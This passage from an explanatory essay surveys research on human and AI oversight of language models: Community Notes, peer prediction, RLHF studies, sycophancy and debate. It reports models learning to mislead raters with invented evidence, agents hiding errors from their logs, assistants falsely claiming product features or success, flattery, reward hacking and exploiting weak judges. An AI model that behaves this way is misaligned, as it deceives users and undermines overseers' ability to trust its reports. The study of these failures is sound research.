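Alyukov and colleagues conclude that gaps in reliable coverage explain their results better than deliberate manipulation of the models. But their test was small, and they asked every question in English on one day in April 2025. They also acknowledge that someone can create such gaps, or "data voids", on purpose. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises Bloomberg's report on 73 leaked documents, in which a Russian agency under Western sanctions planned about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. The documents leave little doubt about the agency's intent, but they don't show that it succeeded.

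In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested popular chatbots with 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. The chatbots did surprisingly well, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), but the AI summaries at the top of some search results warranted more caution.

Developers can also remove known propaganda sites. The team that built TildeOpen, an openly available language model, excluded the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data. GDI proposes a regularly updated exclusion list, though it has an interest in the idea because it supplies such lists to advertisers. A list stops working when the material moves to a site it doesn't cover. Microsoft's Copilot stopped citing Pravda sites in March 2025 and then began citing the network's posts on a Russian social media platform, according to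 The Decoder. An exclusion list also can't fill a data void. A chatbot with no reliable source left should say that it doesn't know, and raters would have to reward that answer.

### Governments and owners

Someone has to decide which sources to exclude, and TildeOpen's developers based their exclusion list partly on EU sanctions. Other governments and some owners openly push for AI models to give particular answers.

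In China, rules in force since August 2023 require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". In a NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. These failures include refusals to answer as well as repeated falsehoods, and most of the difference came from refusals to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive. The pressure can also reach foreign models through their sources. In another NewsGuard audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (2026), eleven leading AI tools repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

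In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write these requirements into their purchasing policies by March 2026. The order doesn't cover models sold to the public, but a company that wants federal contracts may apply the same requirements to them to avoid maintaining two versions. The dispute is about who decides whether an answer is true and neutral, since few people would object to the requirements themselves.

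Owners can act faster than governments. In June 2025 the chatbot Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, called this false and said he was working on it. In early July xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. The company removed that instruction within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

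Medians and better sampling don't protect against this sort of pressure, because raters follow instructions, and an owner who changes the instructions can change the ratings without persuading any rater. Publishing the instructions helps a little. Outsiders could trace the change in Grok because xAI publishes some of its instructions, and voters and customers can at least argue about instructions that are public.

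### Notes that both camps find helpful

Community Notes was designed for a crowd in which many people rate along partisan lines. Users of X write and rate notes on misleading posts, and an algorithm decides which notes everyone sees. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), titled after the programme's original name, describes how the algorithm finds notes that raters in both camps support.

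A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", as the post *Community Notes by X* explains. The algorithm then looks for the numbers that best fit all the ratings in this formula:

rating = μ + user intercept + note intercept + user factor × note factor

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and the user intercept measures how generous a rater is. The user factor places each rater on a scale of viewpoints, and the note factor measures how much a note appeals to one end of that scale. The algorithm infers the scale from which raters tend to agree with each other, without being given labels for who is left-wing or right-wing. The note intercept is the support that remains after accounting for raters' generosity and viewpoints. X shows a note if this intercept is high enough, and its published guide sets the standard threshold at 0.40.

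Suppose μ is 0.3 and all raters are equally generous, with an intercept of 0. Left-leaning raters have a factor of −1 and right-leaning raters have a factor of +1. Two notes get 100 ratings each, and every rating is either "helpful" or "not helpful".

| | Partisan note | Note with support in both camps |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
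| Overall share who find it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| Note factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note intercept | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For the partisan note, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for a left-leaning rater and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for a right-leaning one, which matches their ratings exactly. For the other note, it gives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 for everyone. A simple vote would favour the partisan note, but X shows only the second. Another thousand left-leaning raters who loved the partisan note wouldn't change its intercept. (The real algorithm also penalises large values, which this example leaves out.)

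The notes that pass seem to be accurate. A 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines found that 97% were entirely accurate, and other studies found that notes reduce the spread of misleading posts, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). But the 2024 study covered only one subject, and medical evidence on it is plentiful.

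Coverage is much weaker. Among human-written notes that have at least ten ratings or a verdict, only 10.4% end up on display. Raters reject 9.0%, and the remaining four fifths stay undecided. Some of these are probably bad or unnecessary, but an accurate note will also stay hidden if one camp refuses to accept it.

Notes also arrive late, because someone has to write each one and it then needs about ten ratings before X can show it. According to one public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, X piloted a new way of scoring notes in November 2025 in response to criticism of the delay.

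AI systems have been writing Community Notes since September 2025, while people still do all the rating. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had proposed this division of labour. By September 2026 the number of notes on display each day had grown by 86%. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind both X and Grok. They report that their AI writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones in June 2026, while its notes took up only 22% of raters' effort. On posts where it and another writer both proposed a note, it was first 60% of the time.

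Even so, the delay remains long enough for many people to see a post before AI writers receive it. X offers these writers feeds of posts that its users have flagged or questioned. Half the posts in the largest feed were already more than three hours old when the writers received them, and half of those in the smallest feed were more than ten hours old.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a less favourable result from an independent test. X displayed 13.07% of the notes from the researchers' own AI writer, compared with 18.02% of human-written notes. The AI writer tended to submit later, so its notes collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that its notes were worse.

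Raters still decide which notes are displayed, but their role has changed too. SpaceXAI's writer uses a model trained on notes that people found helpful. Other models then filter out drafts that are unlikely to succeed, and the system deletes some notes after as few as three ratings. People therefore judge notes that software has already selected as likely to win their approval. On 42% of posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw no need for an alternative, but some human writers may never have seen the post. The 97% figure predates AI writers, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of their notes.

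Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the Community Notes algorithm gives all raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology, so a careless rater counts as much as a careful one. They propose a version that also accounts for the quality of ratings, partly to make manipulation harder. Changes like this would not remove a misconception that both ideological camps share.

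A developer could use the same formula on ratings of chatbot answers. Many people would need to rate the same answers, and each person would need to rate many answers, for the algorithm to separate a rater's viewpoint from an answer's quality. But many collections of ratings have only one judgement for each pair of answers.

### Answers that are more popular than expected

When most of a crowd is wrong, the people who know better can sometimes be identified by what they expect others to say. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), by Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy, describes how. They asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

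The researchers also asked everyone to predict how others would answer. Suppose 65% say yes and, on average, expect 85% of people to agree. The other 35% know the capital is Harrisburg but realise that many people don't, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is then about 80% yes (0.65 × 85% + 0.35 × 70%) and 20% no. Since 35% said no, that answer is more popular than the crowd predicted. The method chooses this *surprisingly popular* answer, which is correct here. Across several kinds of question, the method produced about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

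The method depends on informed people knowing that others are misinformed. If the 35% had assumed that everyone knew about Harrisburg, they would have predicted few yes votes, and the method could have chosen the wrong answer. It also fails when a mistaken minority knows that it is a minority. Suppose 10% of people believe that the Moon landings were faked, and people expect on average that 5% will say so. "Faked" is then the surprisingly popular answer. Raters with a stake in the result can also misreport their predictions as well as their answers.

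With peer prediction, a developer can reward honest effort without knowing the right answers by paying raters based on how their reports compare with other raters'. In one simple version, a rater earns a point when she and a second rater agree about the same claim, and loses a point when her verdict on one claim matches the second rater's verdict on a different claim. Suppose half the claims are true and careful raters are right 80% of the time. They agree about the same claim 68% of the time and about different claims 50% of the time, so each earns 0.18 points on average. A lazy rater who marks everything true earns nothing on average, because she agrees with the second rater as often on different claims as on the same one.

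But the payment rewards any signal that raters share, including a bad one. If both raters mark a claim true whenever the answer is long, and half the answers are long, their ratings always match on the same claim and match half the time on different claims. Each rater then earns 0.5 points, nearly three times what they would earn for careful work. Peer prediction therefore depends on the truth being the easiest thing for raters to coordinate on. That may be the case for people who work alone and have good evidence, but it is doubtful for those who rely on the same shortcut or misleading website.

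*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) tested peer prediction on AI models. Malicious training had made a model with 8 billion weights less truthful. Retraining it with a reward based on peer prediction recovered most of the lost truthfulness, even when a model about 60 times smaller supplied the reward. An ordinary AI judge did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer prediction resisted deception better as the size gap grew.

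If that result holds up, weak supervisors could check strong systems without understanding their answers. The method would still require models that don't all make the same mistakes. If several models had learned a false story from the same network of websites, each would predict the others' false answers well, and the method would reward them for it.

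## Does training on approval reward being convincing over being right?

Even if nobody manipulates the ratings, training a model on human approval could favour answers that only seem right. Suppose a chatbot drafts several answers to a question and a rater picks the one she finds most convincing. Of the drafts, 60% are correct and 30% are plainly wrong, and she can tell these apart. The other 10% are wrong but more convincing than the correct ones, perhaps because they cite an impressive study that doesn't exist.

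With n drafts, she picks a correct one if none of them is convincingly wrong and at least one is correct. The probability that none is convincingly wrong is 0.9^n. This includes the cases in which every draft is plainly wrong, which have probability 0.3^n, so

P(correct) = 0.9^n − 0.3^n

For two drafts this is 0.81 − 0.09, or 72%. For four it is 0.656 − 0.008, or about 65%.

| Drafts | She picks a correct one | She picks a plainly wrong one | She picks a convincingly wrong one | She picks a correct one, if correct drafts are the most convincing |
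|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| 2 | 72% | 9% | 19% | 84% |
| 4 | 65% | 1% | 34% | 97% |
| 16 | 19% | 0% | 81% | Almost 100% |

Choosing among a few drafts helps because it removes the blunders. Adding more drafts after that does harm, because a larger set is more likely to contain a convincing error. The last column gives her results if she finds correct drafts more convincing than any wrong one. She then picks a wrong draft only when every draft is wrong, so her chance of picking a correct one is 1 − 0.4^n, which approaches 100% as n grows.

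In both cases the rater likes the chosen answer more as the number of drafts grows, so a developer can't tell the cases apart from rising approval. Asking more raters won't help if they all find the same errors convincing. Even rare convincing errors can do damage. If they make up 1% of drafts and plain errors make up 39%, the rater picks a correct draft 85% of the time with 16 drafts, but only 37% of the time with 100.

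RLHF doesn't literally choose among 16 drafts, and its usual penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the selection, much as choosing among fewer drafts would. Experiments are needed to show whether this selection makes models more accurate or only more convincing.

### More approval, no more accuracy

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, which they released in 2024 and published at a machine-learning conference in 2025. They had people judge a model's answers in the reading task and its programs in the companion task, before and after RLHF.

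They hired 35 people for the reading task through Upwork, a website for freelancers. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The readers could see the passage during their three minutes, and the programmers had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for accurate verdicts. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

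Wen and colleagues tried two reward models on the reading task, one trained on people's verdicts on answers of this kind and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
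|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. The rate at which raters accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the paper writes as 24.1% and 18.3%. Relative to their starting values, both rates rose by about 60%.

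In the first setting, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than tossing a coin. Wen and colleagues counted an unsure rater as rejecting the answer, so some of these errors came from raters who were unsure about a correct answer. The last column doesn't have this problem, and it covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the questions didn't become harder.

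The raters' written reasons help explain why they accepted more errors. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which alerted raters to the error. After training, it argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics that one rater cited as the reason for agreeing. Its programs also became harder to read, so raters relied on the few tests they wrote themselves. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the raters' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but raters rejected it because its mistake was easy to find.

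Less effort by the raters doesn't explain the result. Readers used the full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds versus 540). When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its accuracy improved, and its errors misled raters much less than those of the models trained on imitations of approval.

### The passages that the model never saw

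Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll (2025) had set out to build on this experiment but came to question it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reran the original code for the reading task and found that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They traced this to the training code, which cut each passage off after 482 tokens, although the average passage has about 5,000. When they asked GPT-4o, it judged that in 86–88% of cases the shortened passage did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage. Training this way could teach a model what a good argument sounds like, but could hardly teach it to be right more often.

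Chandna and colleagues then gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model. They had to use a newer model, Llama 3.1, to process the longer text, and they also let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

They also tried the newer model with the shortened passages. Its accuracy stayed near chance, but it didn't fall as the reward rose, whereas it had fallen when they reran the original code. So the model couldn't improve because the passages were missing text, and it stopped getting worse because of the change of model or the added reasoning. They did not test those two changes separately because each run took eight expensive processors about three days.

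Their check covered only one of the three settings, the one that used Chatbot Arena votes. They did not retrain the programming model. About a third of the programming problems were too long for the limit, and a 384-token output cap may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Above all, they did not repeat the study with human raters.

The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the reward model was deliberately not shown the passage, because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole text either. Chandna's team replied that those judges had other ways to check an argument, and that the paper never mentioned the restriction. The original team also argued that many companies shorten texts because they can't afford to train on long ones, and that people with little time can't check a long article anyway. The original team still describes the misleading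 behaviour as unintended.

This reply works better for the reward model than for the chatbot. Raters often judge answers without seeing the evidence, so a reward model without access to it is a fair imitation of them. But a developer gains nothing by training a model on questions it has no means of answering.

The human results still show that a model can learn to mislead real people when its training rewards how an argument sounds and gives it little chance to be right. The raters had the whole passage, and they accepted many more of the model's errors after it was trained. But the study doesn't show that RLHF usually has this effect when the model could earn the same reward by being right, and the corrected run suggests that accuracy can improve a great deal in that case.

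Nobody has measured whether the corrected model's remaining errors were more convincing. If they were, raters could be accepting almost as many errors as before, even though accuracy rose by 23 points. Suppose the share of errors that raters accept had risen from 41% to 65%, as in the first setting. Training cut the share of wrong answers from 51% to 28%, so accepted errors would have fallen only from 21% of all answers (0.51 × 0.41) to 18% (0.28 × 0.65).

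### When the rater sees only the log

A more general problem is that raters can't always see everything a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models RLHF in this situation. The rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and judges the outcome accordingly. The reward model learns her judgements, so training favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value, which may differ from its true value.

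For any way of behaving, the two are related by

average apparent value = average true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If no behaviour both is best and looks best, the behaviour that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the one that is truly best. The gap between its apparent and true value is therefore larger, so by the equation the rater must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They call the reduced underestimation *overjustification*, because the system gives up some real value to make a good impression.

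One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the rater, who reads only its log. Some invented numbers show how hiding errors can improve the agent's rating. The installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 5. A failure is worth −4 if the log reports it and −5 if it doesn't, because the user takes longer to find the fault. If the log is empty, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent never tried (worth 0) and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, so she values an empty log at −1.

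| | Agent shows errors | Agent hides errors |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a success | 5 | 5 |
| True value of a failure | −4 | −5 |
| Apparent value of a failure | −4 | −1 |
| Average true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average apparent value | 0.5 | 2 |

Training would teach this agent to hide its errors. A more suspicious rater could prevent that, but only if she thought an empty log was more than 80% likely to mean a hidden failure, because only then would an empty log look worse to her than an error message.

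However, suspicion can backfire. In another example, a successful installation normally prints no message. A rater who distrusts silence will prefer an agent that prints a long report, even though she would rather not read one. The agent then learns to produce reports that waste her time.

Lang and colleagues assume an unlimited number of comparisons, so collecting more would not solve the problem. They also assume that the same events always leave the same traces, that training finds the best-looking behaviour, and that the rater chooses whatever she expects to be better, apart from random noise. They consider this last assumption generous to raters. But the result applies only where the best behaviour doesn't also look best, and it doesn't show how often that happens. It also doesn't imply that training always produces deception, because it would hold even if training produced only overjustification.

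A developer who knew what the rater believed when she saw each log could correct for the effect of those beliefs on her ratings. In four small simulated cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, one of them by luck. But a rater's beliefs are hard to know, and sometimes knowing them isn't enough. In the installation example, a successful run leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the developer can't tell from the ratings whether the rater would value those two successes differently.

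### Satisfied customers who should have bought nothing

Shopping advice is a realistic case in which the system has more information than the person who judges it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small models to advise customers who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The assistant was given the specifications of three products, while the customer could see at most their prices and had to ask about the rest. During training, a larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customers, made their choices and rated the service, with no people involved.

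Liang and colleagues scored each purchase as follows:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the feature she needed
- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid

When the simulated customers rated the service right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose throughout training. Over the same period, the average score fell below zero, so by the end they would have done better to buy nothing.

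In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) then examined what these models told customers. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to truth. The researchers varied the information the assistant had about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature.

| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature, before training | Claimed the feature, after training |
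|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training makes the assistant's "yes" nearly uninformative. If the three situations are equally common, a customer who hears "yes" before training can be 73% confident that the specifications support it (87.5 out of 120.2). After training, she can be only 39% confident (97.8 out of 250.2), slightly more than the 33% she could have been without asking.

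The model seems to have kept much of its information about the products. Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave each answer as a measure of its belief. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims. It is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training, whereas a model that had merely become confused about the products would still have made claims that matched its beliefs.

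The trained model also made more true but misleading statements, such as praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Such statements became almost twice as damaging to customers' scores. In 2,400 scenarios outside shopping, with 100 kinds of assistant, various kinds of misleading language became only about 8 to 10 percentage points more common.

The language model o3-mini decided which answers counted as misleading. In two studies with 1,200 and 300 people, it agreed with the majority of human judges 70–90% of the time, although the people agreed only weakly among themselves. The experiment shows what happens when a model trains on the approval of a simulated customer, played by another model, that can't check its claims. Real customers might be warier, or might give a bad rating when the television arrived.

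Liang and colleagues propose, in effect, waiting for the television. They had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase and showed the judge the outcome before asking for a rating. The conversation didn't influence the simulated outcome, so the assistant could no longer earn a better rating by raising false hopes. Both satisfaction and the purchase scores then rose during training. In a separate study, people who used the assistant trained this way made better purchases and were more satisfied than people who used the one trained on immediate ratings. This supports Silver and Sutton's complaint that raters judge too early, though a simulation can show the judge only the consequences that somebody thought to include.

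Developers can also reward only checked results instead of approval. That removes the advantage of sounding right, but it doesn't teach a model to admit when it is wrong. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on puzzles that involved combining four numbers to reach a target. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right. At the start, the model usually admitted when its attempt had failed.

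The 20 trained models solved similar shares of the puzzles, between 34% and 49%. But the share of failures they reported ranged from 26% to 90%, and they falsely claimed success in 9–28% of their failures. On average they were nearly as candid as the original model, so the training didn't consistently push them towards concealment. But it didn't reward candour either, and tiny differences in how the computer rounded numbers were enough to change how candid a model became. Feng and colleagues made the models more consistent by penalising them for drifting from their original behaviour after a failure, though the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

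### Thumbs up for flattery

The clearest case outside a laboratory was an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update led ChatGPT to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained in two posts that it had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked helpful on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

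The checks before the release also depended heavily on approval. The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

This is good evidence that approval can make a widely used model worse, but it isn't a controlled experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish results that would separate their effects. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish the approval of users from that of hired raters, and accept that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in commercial systems. A user who asks about her own business plan wants it to be good, while a paid rater doesn't share that hope and may have instructions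 to mark flattery down.

Controlled studies confirm that users tend to like sycophantic answers. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did when answering requests for advice. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right.

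Steve Rathje and colleagues found a similar preference on political topics the same year, in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them, and regarded the agreeable ones as unbiased and the challenging ones as biased. This makes the problem hard to fix by changing the rating question, because a developer who replaced "Did you like this answer?" with "Was this answer fair?" might reward the same flattery.

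These studies measure what people prefer, not what a model learns from those preferences. Whether training makes a model cater to them depends on how much weight user ratings get and what else the developer rewards. This is consistent with OpenAI's account, which attributes sycophancy to a change in the balance between rewards. The account also suggests that developers can restrain sycophancy by measuring it and rewarding something that counteracts it.

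### Persuasive and less accurate

Approval is one sign that an answer has convinced someone, but a developer could also measure whether it changed the person's mind. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) measured this in experiments with 19 language models on 707 political issues. Nearly 77,000 people in the UK reported their views before and after, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made.

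Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and the choice of instructions made them up to 27% more so. In one method, which closely resembles the example with the drafts, a reward model picked the one of several candidate replies that it predicted would be most persuasive. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

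So a person who rates an answer more highly because it contains many facts may be rewarding mistakes. One plausible reason for the mistakes is that a model keeps making claims after it runs out of relevant facts that it has right. The experiment doesn't establish that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, because these models' task was to change political opinions and nobody rewarded them for accuracy. A chatbot that answers questions about train times has less to gain from a wrong answer, because the user will soon discover the mistake.

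Skill in argument may not protect raters either. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A rater who judges such a system by how well it argues is relying on the quality it can most easily produce. Checking its claims one by one would work better, but a rater with three minutes and a long passage can't check many without help.

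## Does help from AI make human judges more accurate?

Raters who can't check a long answer on their own might be able to with help from another AI system, which could look for errors, argue the opposite case or split the work into smaller questions. But if that system makes the same mistakes as the one under review, raters may become more confident in those mistakes.

With AI help, a judge may be more accurate than she was alone but still less accurate than the AI system she is judging. A developer who only wanted right answers could then use the system's answers without her. She is useful as a check only if she is often right when the system is wrong, so her accuracy on those questions matters more than her overall accuracy.

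### How debate works

The best-known proposal is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei put forward in 2018:

1. Two copies of an AI system take opposite answers to a question.
2. Over several rounds, each argues for its own answer and attacks the other's.
3. A judge who knows less than either of them reads the arguments and picks a winner.
4. If developers are using the debate for training, they reward the winner.

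Like iterated amplification, debate is meant to reduce a question too big for a person to one she can settle. For example, two debaters might disagree about whether a 300-page lease lets a landlord keep a deposit. One cites clause 41, which requires him to return it within 30 days. The other replies that a later clause overrides clause 41. The first asks which clause, and the judge now has to read only a few lines.

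Irving and his co-authors started from the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A false answer conflicts with the facts somewhere. When the opposing debater points to the conflict, the liar has to concede it or invent another falsehood, which the opponent can also attack. The honest debater only has to expose one falsehood that the judge can recognise. If the premise is right, honest debaters win more often, and training on the verdicts makes the systems more honest.

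The premise depends on the judge as much as the debaters, because a dishonest debater can win without a consistent story if it steers the dispute to a point on which the judge is mistaken. Suppose a question touches on 20 points, and the judge would rule wrongly on a random 5% of such points. If the debate settled on one point at random, she would be right 95% of the time. But a dishonest debater that knew which points she would get wrong could steer the debate to one of them, and the chance that there is at least one among the 20 is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The honest debater can try to explain her mistake, so the dishonest one would win 64% of the time only if such explanations always failed.

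Adding two judges with the same misconceptions wouldn't change this figure. If the three judges' misconceptions were unrelated, a majority would be wrong on only about 0.7% of points, and the chance of a usable error would fall to 14%. Konstantinos Voudouris and two colleagues have argued on theoretical grounds that varied juries might reduce this *judge hacking*, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

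Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training models to debate before a weaker AI judge made them more accurate at mathematics, but they also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment that year, debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure) than ordinary training on AI feedback.

### Debaters who can see what the judge can't

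In the first tests with people, in 2022, short debates didn't help judges answer hard reading questions. Later experiments let the debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see. In that setting, Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single AI system or person argues to the judge for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges who couldn't see the passage reached up to 88% accuracy after debates between language models. But when Zachary Kenton and colleagues used AI judges on tasks where the debaters had no information that the judges lacked, the judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered directly.

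A judge who can't see the passage can learn a lot from two debaters who quote it. So the successes show that debate can give judges information they lack, but not whether it can correct a judge who already believes something false.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested whether help from AI made people more accurate when judging claims about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 judges with mainstream views on the disease and 34 who were sceptics. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. In the debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either copy. In the consultancy sessions, one copy argued for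 an answer that was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges about seven points more accurate. The paper's summary gives debate's benefit as 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptics, but those figures are the gaps between debate and consultancy at the end. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The 4.7-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2).

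Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

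Consultancy does badly partly because researchers set the consultant to be right only half the time. The study's breakdown of sessions implies that judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was about 60%. If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time. That is better than the 70% they reached with debate, but they would score 90% by accepting every answer. Consultancy would match debate if the consultant were right about 70% of the time.

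So consultancy is a good test of whether a persuasive system can mislead people, but a poor simulation of a chatbot that is usually right. The developer of such a chatbot needs to know whether judges can find its occasional errors.

### Who changes their mind

Carro and colleagues chose topics on which most people have weaker opinions, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. In their example, participants first said whether they thought humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two more specific statements: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. About half the participants held the correct general belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two specific statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each, and participants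 chose again. Participants were told not to look anything up.

The full study had 507 participants in five experiments. Two of these compared debate with consultancy, and each person judged a single question.

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
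| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence before and after | 58% → 68% | 57% → 73% |

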